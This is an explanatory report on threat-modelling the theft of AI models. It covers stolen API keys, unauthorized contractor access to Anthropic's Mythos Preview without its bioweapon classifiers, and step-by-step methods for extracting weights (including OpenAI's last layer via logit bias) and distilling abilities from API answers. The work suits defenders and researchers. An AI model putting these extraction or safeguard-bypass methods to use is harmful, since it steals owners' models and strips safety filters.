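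Thieves find keys in code repositories and poorly secured file shares, or collect them with malicious software packages that developers install by mistake. Some steal a developer's whole account instead. With a privileged account, they can create new keys, turn off alerts and logs, and remove spending limits, so a limit offers little protection if the account it applies to can remove it. Unit 42 recommends spending limits, alerts for unusual use, a review of privileged accounts, credentials that expire quickly, and network rules that stop a key from working outside the company. It also recommends gateways like those Palo Alto Networks sells, but most of its recommendations need no special product.

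Victims seldom get the money back, according to Unit 42. Larkmoor has an incentive to tolerate key theft, because it can earn revenue by billing the customer for every query a thief makes with a stolen key. A threat model that counted only Larkmoor's own losses would therefore rank key theft near the bottom. Larkmoor could fix much of the problem by giving every new account a spending cap that only a second person can raise.

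### The unauthorised use of Mythos

Outsiders may also want a model because its owner won't sell it to them. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but kept it from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) counts 12 launch partners, including Anthropic, and about 40 other organisations with access. Two weeks after the announcement, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since 7 April. Bloomberg spoke to an unnamed source, and the group supplied screenshots and a live demonstration.

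SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that one member of the forum worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and that the group used that person's credentials. It also reports that the group used details from a data breach at Mercor, an AI training start-up, to help locate the model. The Next Web adds that the group guessed the model's web address from the pattern Anthropic used for other models.

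The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the group that gained access to Mythos used it for harmless tasks. Avoiding cyberattacks may have helped the group escape notice, SiliconANGLE reports. Tim Mackey of the security firm Black Duck compared Anthropic's publicity to a capture-the-flag contest, in which players win by getting in. A company that announces a model but withholds it should expect enthusiasts of this kind, though few threat models include them.

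Anthropic published its findings in a risk report in August. According to The Next Web's summary, the company received an outside tip in April. Anthropic found that a handful of contractors at data-labelling vendors had used a security flaw to get an API key and had then run models their work did not require. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it. Nobody took weights, reached customer data or breached the company's core networks.

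These are probably two accounts of one incident. Both involve contractors and Mythos Preview in April, and the two weeks match the gap between the model's announcement and Bloomberg's story. But they differ on the method. The press described one contractor's credentials and a guessed address, while Anthropic found several contractors and a flaw that exposed a key. The Next Web's summary of the findings does not mention the forum. Bloomberg's source also claimed the group could reach other unreleased models. Anthropic's finding that the contractors used more than one model fits that claim but does not confirm it.

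Lindner concluded that if a random online forum could get in, China already had. Anthropic's findings neither support this nor rule it out, and Lindner offered no evidence beyond the ease of the method. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) is slightly reassuring about misuse, because its cases from December 2025 to August 2026 all involve the less restricted Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. But the report covers only a selection of the abuse that Anthropic noticed.

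### Why a network perimeter is not enough

A traditional threat model covers the ways an outsider might get through the perimeter of the company's network. This approach works for protecting the weights. In the Mythos incident the perimeter apparently held, since the weights and core networks were untouched, but it did not protect the use of the model, because the request came from a contractor's side with a working key.

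A server can check every key against a list of the models its holder needs for work, and such a check would probably have made a guessed address useless. Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, therefore went too far when he told SiliconANGLE that access controls are "a policy, not an architecture" and that policies fail. The weakness was that Anthropic's controls and its vendors' controls did not match. An inventory can reveal such a mismatch if it records both what each key can access and what its holder is supposed to access.

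Paying customers are harder to guard against because they have permission to use the model. An attacker can buy an account, learn how the model refuses requests, and practise injected instructions on it before trying them on a product that uses the same model. Each query follows the rules or appears to. The attacker may then continue offline, for instance by training a copy on the answers, so Larkmoor may see only ordinary queries.

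Larkmoor should therefore ask how much someone could take through each account, inside or outside its network, and how soon anyone would notice. Checking customers' identities helps, but an attacker can still pass the checks or use a key that an honest customer has lost.

### Larkmoor's inventory

Larkmoor's team spends a week asking each department who can reach the model. In the table, "possible" and "costly" mean the same as before.

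| Who or what | Number | Access | Possible | Costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API customers | 1 million accounts | Inference API | Use | Abilities, fragments of training data |
| Customers who open support tickets | The same accounts | Product | Other customers' files, limited use | Abilities |
| Reseller | 1 company with 8,000 users | Passes on API traffic | Use, its users' prompts and answers | Abilities, fragments of training data |
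| Labelling contractors | 600 people at 2 vendors | API, with unreleased versions and no filters | Use | Abilities, fragments of training data |
| Cloud partner | 1 company, number of staff unknown | Runs some of the serving machines | Use, live requests | Weights, abilities |
| Serving engineers | 25 people | Control the serving machines | Use, live requests | Weights, abilities |
| Registry readers | 12 people and 40 automated accounts | Read the weight files | Weights, abilities | Use outside Larkmoor, fragments of training data |
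| Training staff | 30 people | Control the training pipeline | All four | None |
| Customer devices | None | Would hold a full copy | None at present | None at present |
| Cameras and other sensors | None | Physical environment | None at present | None at present |

Three entries need immediate action. The registry has 40 automated accounts, more than it has human readers, and the team can name the purpose of only 28. It should disable the other 12 and see what breaks. The cloud partner has not told Larkmoor how many of its administrators can reach the serving machines, and Larkmoor should require an answer in the next contract. The contractors can use unreleased versions without filters, although most of them only rate answers from the public model.

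The support agent is the entry on the list that puts data at the greatest risk, because any of a million accounts could try to reach other customers' files through it. Only 30 people control the pipeline that holds the training set. Larkmoor can reduce the risk from the agent without changing the model, by letting the agent open only the files of the customer who sent the ticket.

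## Estimating how much of a model's parameters queries can reveal

Larkmoor's inventory lists a million API customers, none of whom can read the weight files. But the model calculates every answer using those weights, so a customer can sometimes work backwards from the answers to the weights. This recovers all the weights of a very simple model, but the most that researchers are publicly known to have recovered from a commercial language model is the last layer, which at Larkmoor would be about 0.3% of the weights.

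### Solving for every parameter of a simple model

A logistic regression estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant *b* (the bias), and turns the total into a probability. If *x* is the list of *d* inputs and *w* the list of *d* weights, the probability is

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w*·*x* + *b*)))

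where *w*·*x* means *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ and so on. Rearranging gives

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *w*·*x* + *b*

An attacker who chose *x* and received *p* knows everything in the equation except *w* and *b*. Each query gives a linear equation in these *d* + 1 unknowns, so *d* + 1 queries are enough to solve for them, provided that none of the equations follows from the others.

A model with two inputs therefore takes three queries.

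| Input | Answer, *p* | log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | *b* = 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.731 | 1 | *w*₁ = 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0.269 | −1 | *w*₂ = −1 |

The attacker can now calculate the model's output for any other input without paying for a query. For the input (3, 1), *w*·*x* + *b* is 2, so *p* is 0.881, which is the figure the owner's API would return.

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, used this method on the commercial services of the time. Copying a logistic regression took 41 queries on average, which would have cost less than ten cents at Google's prices. A related attack on Amazon's service took 650 queries and 70 seconds to copy a model that recognised handwritten digits. The researchers had trained the target models in their own accounts. Those services have since changed, but a lender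 that sells exact probabilities from a logistic regression today is just as exposed to this method. The number of queries depends only on the number of parameters, not on how much data the lender trained on.

A rough estimate for other small models starts from the number of parameters and the number of values in each answer. Tramèr and colleagues also attacked a neural network with 2,225 parameters that returned five probabilities per query. Its equations are not linear, so they had to search for a solution by repeated adjustment. Their copy agreed with the original on 98.7% of test cases after 2,225 queries and on 99.96% after 11,125.

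Hiding the probabilities increased the number of queries needed to attack simple yes-or-no models about 50-fold, to an average of about 2,050. Few owners would notice even that many queries.

### Accuracy, fidelity and functional equivalence

When someone reports having copied a model, it is worth asking what they measured. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, distinguish three goals:

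- Accuracy is how often the copy gives the right answer.
- Fidelity is how often the copy gives the same answer as the original, on a stated set of inputs.
- Functional equivalence means that the copy gives the same answer as the original on every possible input.

Suppose a classifier gets 90 of 100 test cases right. A copy that gets all 100 right has an accuracy of 100% but a fidelity of 90%, because it disagrees with the original on ten cases. If the copy instead gave the same answers as the original, including the ten mistakes, its accuracy would be 90% and its fidelity 100%. Larkmoor's rival wants accuracy, and the spammer wants fidelity.

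Training a copy on the original model's answers can achieve good accuracy but tends to fall short on fidelity. Jagielski and colleagues found that even an attacker with the original's exact training set would reach only about 93.4% fidelity in their experiment, because training involves random choices that the attacker cannot repeat. An attacker who needs a closer match has to recover the original's parameters.

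They also proved that no method can do this with few queries for every network. A designer could build a network that returns zero on all but a tiny fraction of inputs. If a nonzero output required ten input features to each take one particular value out of 256, an attacker might need about 10²⁴ queries to find one. Practical attacks work because ordinary trained networks are not built this way.

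### Recovering a network from its bends

Many neural networks are made of ReLU neurons. Each neuron calculates *w*·*x* + *b* and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network's output along any straight line through the possible inputs is therefore a chain of straight segments, with a bend wherever a neuron switches on or off.

A network with one neuron and two inputs shows what a bend reveals:

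*f*(*x*, *y*) = 3 × max(0, 2*x* + *y* − 4)

With *y* at 0, the output stays at zero until *x* reaches 2, then rises by 6 for each unit of *x*. With *x* at 0, the output stays at zero until *y* reaches 4, then rises by 3 for each unit of *y*. The slopes show that the weight on *x* is twice the weight on *y*, and the position of the bend gives the bias on the same scale. But an attacker cannot use queries to distinguish this function from 6 × max(0, *x* + *y*/2 − 2), because the two always give the same output. Functional equivalence is therefore the most an attacker can achieve through queries, even with unlimited time.

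In a larger network the output usually slopes on both sides of a bend, so the attacker measures how much the slope changes. This gives the neuron's weights up to scale and sign, where the sign determines which side of the bend the neuron is active on. Jagielski and colleagues worked out the signs with a few more queries and then solved for the second layer directly. Their networks recognised handwritten digits and had a single hidden layer (a layer between the inputs and the outputs). They recovered 12,500 parameters with about 150,000 queries and 100,000 parameters with about 1.2 million. The larger copy disagreed with its original on 2 of 10,000 test images.

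Deeper networks are harder to extract because a bend can come from any layer. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) recovered the first layer, used it to calculate the second layer's inputs, and repeated the process through the remaining layers. They compared this to breaking a cipher, and cryptographers have since taken up the problem. They assumed that the attacker knows the architecture, can send any numbers as input, and receives full outputs calculated to 64-bit precision, a combination that few public APIs allow.

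Reports of success on deep networks need careful reading. *Navigating the Deep* (2025) points out that an earlier attack on deeper networks assumed the neurons' weights were known up to sign, although the method for finding them could not work in the deeper layers. End-to-end results, in which researchers start with only queries and finish with a working copy of the model, are better evidence that an attack works.

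### When the API returns only a label

An API that returns only a label, such as "dog" or "car", reveals the border where the model scores the two labels equally, but not the slopes of those scores. An attacker can find a point on this border by gradually changing an image of a dog into an image of a car until the label changes, and can then follow the border from there. The border is flat except for bends where a neuron switches on or off.

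In *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) developed an early attack of this kind, but its computing time grew exponentially with network size, and they demonstrated it on at most four neurons. In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024) found a much faster way to determine the signs. They reported recovering all 935,370 parameters of an image classifier, for which the earlier attack would have needed about 2²⁵⁶ steps.

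That result is weaker than it sounds because the test used access to the network's internals while determining the signs, which a real attacker would not have (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026, *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*). *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) describes another obstacle. A single neuron that is almost always active can stop the attack, and observing it switch off becomes exponentially harder as the network gets deeper. The paper's solution is to work out that neuron's weights from the next layer.

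Ito and colleagues then carried out what they believe is the first complete attack on trained deep networks using only labels. Their targets had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each and classified small pictures of digits or clothing. They recovered every neuron except those that never or almost never become active. The copies gave the same label as the originals on more than 98% of test inputs. These inputs were random noise, so the figure does not measure how well the copies would match the originals on real pictures.

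The next table compares this attack with earlier ones in which the attacker saw full numerical outputs. The queries per parameter are simple divisions.

| Attack | Attacker sees | Hidden layers | Parameters | Queries | Queries per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues | Full outputs | 1 | 12,500 | 150,000 | 12 |
| Carlini and colleagues (2020) | Full outputs | 1 | 100,480 | 3 million | 30 |
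| Carlini and colleagues (2020) | Full outputs | 2 | 4,020 | 370,000 | 92 |
| Ito and colleagues | Labels only | 4 | 13,500 | 5.3 billion | 390,000 |
| Ito and colleagues | Labels only | 6 | 14,100 | 106 billion | 7.5 million |

The label-only networks were also deeper, so the lack of numerical outputs does not account for the whole increase. Still, even though these models fit in a few dozen kilobytes, the attack on four layers would take two months at a thousand queries a second, and the attack on six layers would take more than three years.

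Extraction may well become more efficient. *Normal Alignment* (2026) improves the recovery of signs, and *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) speeds up sorting out which bends belong to the same neuron. But Ito and colleagues used nearly all of their queries to find the bends, and they name this as a problem for future work.

### Recovering the last layer of a language model

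None of these attacks works on a language model behind an ordinary API. The input is a series of tokens, so the attacker cannot change it by a tiny amount and measure the slope of the output. Language models are also much larger and contain several kinds of component besides ReLU neurons. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) describes an attack that avoids these problems by starting from the output layer.

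A language model calculates its logits *z* from the hidden vector *h* as *z* = *W h*, so every *z* is a linear combination of the columns of *W*. Larkmoor's *W* has only 12,288 columns for 100,000 logits, so the logits cannot all vary independently.

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three tokens, a hidden dimension of two, and a *W* that always makes the third logit the sum of the other two. An attacker collects the logit vectors (2, 1, 3), (1, 4, 5) and (3, 5, 8). The third vector is the sum of the first two, and any further vector would also be a combination of them. The number of linearly independent vectors therefore stays at two, which is the hidden dimension.

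For a real model, the attacker sends many different prompts and puts the logit vectors side by side in a matrix *Q*. Then

*Q* = *W H*

where the columns of *H* are the hidden vectors for those prompts. The rank of *Q* is the number of independent columns. It cannot exceed the hidden dimension, and it normally reaches it once the attacker has collected enough vectors. Because computers round their results, the attacker has to allow for small errors. A standard method called singular value decomposition writes *Q* as *U* Σ *V*ᵀ, where Σ lists how strongly the data varies in each independent direction. The list drops sharply where the real variation ends and the rounding errors begin. With Pythia-1.4B, an open model whose hidden dimension is 2,048, slightly more than 2,048 vectors were enough to locate the drop almost exactly.

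The same decomposition reveals the layer itself, up to a linear transformation:

*U* Σ = *W G*

Here *G* is a square matrix unknown to the attacker. The attacker cannot recover it from the logits, because a model with the last layer *W G* would produce the same logits if its earlier layers produced *G*⁻¹*h* instead of *h*. At Larkmoor, *G* would have about 151 million entries, so roughly 12% of the information in *W* would stay hidden.

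No commercial API known to the researchers returned complete logits. OpenAI's returned the log probabilities of the five likeliest tokens, and it also let customers add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens, which is useful for steering the output. The researchers added the same large bias *B* to four tokens at a time, which pushed them into the top five alongside the token that was already likeliest. For a boosted token *i* and that reference token *r*,

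log *p*ᵢ − log *p*ᵣ − *B* = *z*ᵢ − *z*ᵣ

The researchers worked through the vocabulary four tokens at a time to rebuild the whole logit vector, except for a constant that doesn't affect the model's probabilities. With OpenAI's permission, they tried this on five of its models.

| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of the whole last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
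| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five hidden dimensions were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The researchers also compared the layers they extracted from ada and babbage with the real ones and found them nearly identical after allowing for *G*. They then deleted the data.

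Victims have checked few attacks on commercial models this thoroughly, so the check is strong evidence that the method worked on the APIs of January 2024. OpenAI and Google have since changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Other providers may not have done so, and a company that still offers both log probabilities and logit biases should assume that the attack works. Removing only the log probabilities would not stop it, because an attacker can also infer the logits by adjusting the biases and observing which token the model outputs, though this took about 15 times as many queries per logit.

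Larkmoor can estimate its exposure from these figures. To find the hidden dimension, an attacker needs the logits of slightly more than 12,288 tokens for each of slightly more than 12,288 prompts. At four logits per query, that takes about 38 million queries. Recovering the whole layer requires all 100,000 logits for each prompt, or about 307 million queries. At the rates implied by the gpt-3.5-turbo estimates, the queries would cost about $1,500 to $6,000, which is too little to deter an attacker, but the time required might. If Larkmoor limited each account to 10,000 queries a day, an attacker with a hundred accounts would need 38 days to find the hidden dimension and about ten months to recover the layer.

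### What the last layer is worth

An attacker who had all 1.23 billion weights in Larkmoor's last layer could not generate a sentence from them alone, because calculating *h* from a prompt takes the other 99.7% of the model.

Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the layer. The hidden dimension is a modest trade secret. It tends to rise with a model's size, so a rival could use it to guess how big Larkmoor's model is or to compare two of Larkmoor's models. The layer might also help with other attacks, or show whether a customised model's last layer differs from the standard model's. Larkmoor could reasonably record this as a leak of technical information and rank it well below weight theft.

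Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack beyond the last layer. An attacker who has *W G* and the full logit vector for a prompt can calculate *G*⁻¹*h* for that prompt, but this isn't enough to repeat the attack on the layer before. The attack works on the last layer because a single multiplication turns a short vector into a much longer one. Earlier layers have no such bottleneck and contain non-linear steps, so collecting more vectors does not produce another revealing drop in the singular values.

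They did suggest a way to find *G*. Companies often round the weights they store to a few allowed values, and very few choices of *G* would produce a matrix containing only those values. In general, though, problems of this type are so hard that some encryption depends on them.

### Newer attacks on the inner layers

Researchers have since made further progress under laboratory conditions. Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of blocks. Each block has an attention part, which lets a token draw on earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) analyses how to recover attention weights in a setting that the paper calls somewhat simplified and without immediate implications.

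The feed-forward networks in transformers often use smooth functions in place of ReLU, so their outputs have no sharp bends. Hasan and Vassilev (2026), in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, measured how the output curves instead. Each hidden neuron adds curvature in its own direction, and they separated these contributions to recover most of the directions in small image models. They then fitted the remaining parameters with further queries and put the rebuilt network back into the original model, which still gave the same top answer more than 92% of the time. Measuring the curvature takes 2*n*² + 1 queries for a network with *n* inputs. Their experiment needed 8,193, but a single block at Larkmoor would need about 302 million.

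Zheng, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*, recovered a complete block with just over a million parameters, using less than half a query per parameter. The attack worked even when the block used 16-bit arithmetic, as many commercial models do. However, the block was synthetic rather than part of a trained model. Zheng and colleagues also describe a November 2026 attack by another team on small synthetic transformers with several layers, but that attack relied on far more precise arithmetic than commercial models use.

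These results weaken the case that the inner layers are mathematically out of reach, but they do not yet threaten a model behind a text API. The attackers in these experiments could feed arbitrary lists of numbers into the component and read its numerical output, whereas Larkmoor's customers send text and get text back. Even with such access, a customer who extracted a million parameters would have only 0.00025% of Larkmoor's model.

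Some products come closer to the laboratory setting. Hasan and Vassilev mention split inference, in which different machines run different parts of a model. If a customer owns one of the machines, the customer can see the numbers passed between machines and may be able to choose them. Larkmoor should therefore check whether any of its interfaces, including old or experimental ones, accepts vectors instead of text or returns the model's internal vectors.

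It should also repeat the estimate at each review, because developing this kind of attack will take less expert time as AI tools improve. Zheng and colleagues disclose that AI contributed substantially to their work, and Ito and colleagues used an OpenAI coding model to write and debug their code.

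## Estimating how far abilities can be copied by distillation

Larkmoor's rival wants a model that does the same work as Larkmoor's, and it can train one on answers that any customer can buy, without needing the inner layers. The attack needs no unusual inputs or output probabilities, so most of the obstacles that protect the weights don't apply. It is less clear how much ability the rival would gain, and well-informed people disagree about this even for the largest known distillation campaigns.

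### The procedure

If the rival wants to match Larkmoor's model at repairing faulty software, it starts by collecting tasks, such as bug reports and the code they describe. Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that this is now often the hardest part, and that datasets have held about a million prompts. Lambert has done this at scale while working on Olmo 3, an open model.

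The rival then sends each task to the API and stores the answer. It may send the same task several times, because some attempts will be wrong. To filter answers to software tasks, it can run each repaired program and keep only the repairs that pass the tests. Essays and legal advice have no such test, so the rival would need people or another model to score them.

An attacker can also keep doubtful answers but give them less weight. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) estimated how much each answer would help a student with its target tasks (*v*) and weighted the answer in proportion to exp(*ηv*), where *η* sets how strongly to favour the most helpful answers. On answers that a defence had altered to make them less useful, this weighting raised the student's accuracy by roughly half compared with weighting all answers equally.

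The last step is to train the student, which is usually an existing model that already handles language well. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes a small example. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1. They had another OpenAI model translate these, and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further on the resulting 10,750 examples.

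### What the student minimises

Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how far the student's predictions are from the teacher's. If the attacker can see the teacher's probabilities, the loss for one position in the text is

*L* = −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log *q*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the teacher gives to token *i* and *q*ᵢ is the student's. The loss is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match. If the attacker sees only the text, the loss depends on the one token *y* that the teacher chose:

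*L* = −log *q*ᵧ

If the teacher gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, training with the first loss gives the student all three numbers at once. With text alone, the attacker would probably see only the first token and train the student to be more certain of it. To learn that the other two were possible, the attacker would have to ask again or find similar passages elsewhere. Averaged over enough answers, the second loss equals the first, so hiding probabilities makes distillation less efficient but doesn't prevent it.

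Distillation originally meant matching probabilities, which most commercial APIs now make impossible. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert therefore prefers the term "synthetic data" for what most people call distillation today.

Alibaba's technical report on its Qwen3 models suggests how much an attacker loses by working from text alone. A student trained on the teacher's finished answers scored 55.0% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school pupils. When the student wrote its own attempts and Alibaba trained it on the teacher's probabilities for each token, it scored 74.4%. Some of the gain may have come from training the student on its own attempts rather than from the probabilities.

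### Traces, transcripts and grades

A student model can learn little from a short answer. Allouah and colleagues give the example of a man who drives 37,000 miles every four months for nine years. Training on the total alone, 999,000 miles, leaves out how to calculate it. A worked solution, called a reasoning trace, includes the steps: multiply 37,000 by three to get 111,000 miles a year, then multiply by nine. The same steps work for problems with other numbers.

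Several leading developers now hide the full reasoning trace or replace it with a summary. Lambert thinks data without the reasoning would be very hard to train on. But Allouah and colleagues trained student models on the summaries that commercial models return, and the students still gained some ability, so summaries reduce the risk but don't remove it.

Tool-use transcripts are valuable for a similar reason. They record details that few people write down, such as which file an agent opened, which command failed and what it tried next. In February 2026, Lambert singled out Claude Opus 4.6 in Interconnects as worth copying for this kind of work because no other model quite matched it, but expected the advantage to shrink within months as other models caught up.

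The teacher can also grade the student's work. In reinforcement learning, the student writes several answers to a prompt, a grader scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. A simple version changes the student's weights in proportion to

Σₖ (*r*ₖ − *r̄*) ∇ log *q*(*y*ₖ)

where *r*ₖ is the score of answer *y*ₖ, *r̄* is the average score, and ∇ log *q*(*y*ₖ) is the change in weights that would make that answer more likely. If four answers score 8, 5, 5 and 2, the average is 5. Training then encourages the first answer, discourages the last and ignores the two in the middle. The student can learn this way from a teacher that never writes out a solution.

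Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* describes DeepSeek as having used Claude as a grader. Lambert doubts that this helped much, since grades from a model are unreliable and the strongest models cost too much to use at every step. Grading eight attempts at each of a million prompts would take eight million queries for a single pass. A cheaper plan is to buy perhaps 100,000 grades and train a grader on them. Lambert suspects that DeepSeek made its small number of requests for something like this, or for a minor experiment.

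### From copied style to copied reasoning

Early results were discouraging for attackers. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) trained open models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters at first found the copies' answers about as good as ChatGPT's, but tests of knowledge and problem-solving showed little or no improvement from this training, except on tasks that the training data covered heavily. The copies had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but not its accuracy.

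DeepSeek changed many people's views of distillation in January 2025. According to TheSequence's *The Trace Is the Teacher* (2026), it used its large reasoning model, R1, to generate around 800,000 solutions, including false starts and corrections. It filtered these for correctness and readability, then trained six smaller open models on them, ranging from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, without reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's report on R1 gives the 32-billion-parameter distilled model a score of 72.6% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 47.0% for the same starting model trained with reinforcement learning instead of distillation.

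Student models have continued to get smaller. In *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter student on a teacher's responses. The student beat several larger models, including some with 32 billion parameters, in mathematics, science and programming.

These results are compatible with the 2023 study, since ability transferred in every case where the training data covered the task. The later teams had much richer data for each task and started from stronger models. DeepSeek also owned its teacher, so it had every trace in full and no query limit. Larkmoor's rival would get only what the API returns, so 72.6% is a poor guide to what it could achieve with the same effort.

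### Six attacks under the same conditions

Studies of distillation are hard to compare because each uses its own models, prompts and budgets. In October 2026, Liu, Zhao and colleagues tried six attacks under matched conditions in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*. The teacher was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and every student began as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Both are open models from Meta. The attacker could see only text.

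Most of the attacks drew on one pool of prompts, four fifths from real conversations with chatbots and the rest from public question sets. Liu and colleagues measured ability as average accuracy on six standard tests. For fidelity, they scored how similar the student's and the teacher's answers were on 3,000 other prompts. A score of 1 means the answers are identical, and values near 0 mean they are no more alike than unrelated texts. The score is not the rate at which the two models agree. They measured repetition as the share of four-word sequences in an answer that repeat earlier ones.

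| Attack | How the student learns | Ability, % | Fidelity | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | Copies the teacher's answers | 61.1 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Model Leeching | Copies only the final answers, cut out of the text | 61.1 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| SODA | Learns to prefer the teacher's answers to its own | 61.1 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| QEDKS | Copies answers to generated questions and follow-ups | 59.1 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
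| LoRD | Compares its own attempts with the teacher's answers | 57.4 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| GAD | Tries to fool a second model that tells it from the teacher | 55.8 | 0.15 | 0.56 |

These figures are for 1,000 queries. SeqKD, the simplest method, did as well as any other, so an attacker needs no special expertise to get the best result here. Scores differed widely between tests, which the averages don't show. GAD had the highest score in school mathematics (86.1%) but the lowest on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (35.1%). The copy made with Model Leeching nearly matched the best on ability, but its wording was little like the teacher's, so a defender who looks for copies by comparing wording could miss one like it.

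Liu and colleagues also varied the budget for four of the attacks.

| Attack | Ability at 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries, % | Fidelity at 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 60.7, 61.1, 60.5 | 0.34, 0.34, 0.14 |
| Model Leeching | 61.7, 61.1, 56.3 | 0.34, 0.07, −0.01 |
| SODA | 60.9, 61.1, 61.4 | 0.34, 0.34, 0.16 |
| QEDKS | 59.9, 59.1, 57.7 | 0.35, 0.35, 0.35 |

Increasing the number of queries from 100 to 10,000 barely changed the ability of the student trained with SeqKD, and lowered its fidelity. This doesn't show that 100 queries are enough to steal a model. Liu and colleagues give no scores for the teacher or for the student before distillation, so we can't tell how much ability was transferred. The flat results suggest that the student already had most of it before training. Liu and colleagues also trained only a small set of added weights, without tuning that set-up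 for each query budget. Even 10,000 queries is only about an eightieth of what DeepSeek used.

The ranking changed with different models. The tests of defences used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the teacher, and the students started from Qwen2.5-7B, which had not been trained to follow instructions. Without any defence, QEDKS reached 63.3% with a fidelity of 0.14, and SeqKD reached 57.6% with a fidelity of −0.02. The ten defences gave similarly uneven results. The benchmark is useful to Larkmoor mainly as a method. Its engineers could repeat it with their own model as the teacher and also report the student's starting score.

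### How much distillation explains rivals' progress

In September 2026 three US security agencies called distillation the "critical core" of Chinese companies' approach to developing models, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). A US official told Reuters that the government sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with US models.

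The best evidence for this view is the effort that companies allegedly put into distillation, since they would be unlikely to bother if the data made no difference. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 16 million exchanges with Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the American think tank SCSP, adds Alibaba and puts the total at 44.8 million. SCSP also reports that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of its release. However, the counts come from Anthropic, and they measure the companies' effort better than they measure how much the companies gained.

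People who credit independent research point to how developers train reasoning models. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) argues that distilled data mostly gives a model a start, and that the large gains come from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. At that stage the model has to learn from its own attempts, so another model's answers are of little use. DeepSeek trained one version of R1 this way without any worked examples, and it learned to reason, though it was less efficient and a little odd. Microsoft (2026) set out to do the same with MAI-Thinking-1, on the principle that a model should learn its capabilities rather than inherit them. Beren doubts that Microsoft removed every reasoning trace from its training data, since the internet is now full of them. Beren's employer, Zyphra, also distils from other companies' models, which gives Beren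 both relevant experience and a stake in the question.

Release dates also help in estimating how much a model gained from distillation. In July 2026 US officials accused Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 to make its Kimi K3. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes a Moonshot employee who pointed out that Fable 5 became public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July. Two weeks is too short to train a leading model from scratch, and Lambert agrees that Fable 5 probably played no part. The dates are a good answer to the charge about Fable 5, but they don't show what Moonshot gained from older Claude models. Anthropic says Moonshot had 3.4 million exchanges with those models.

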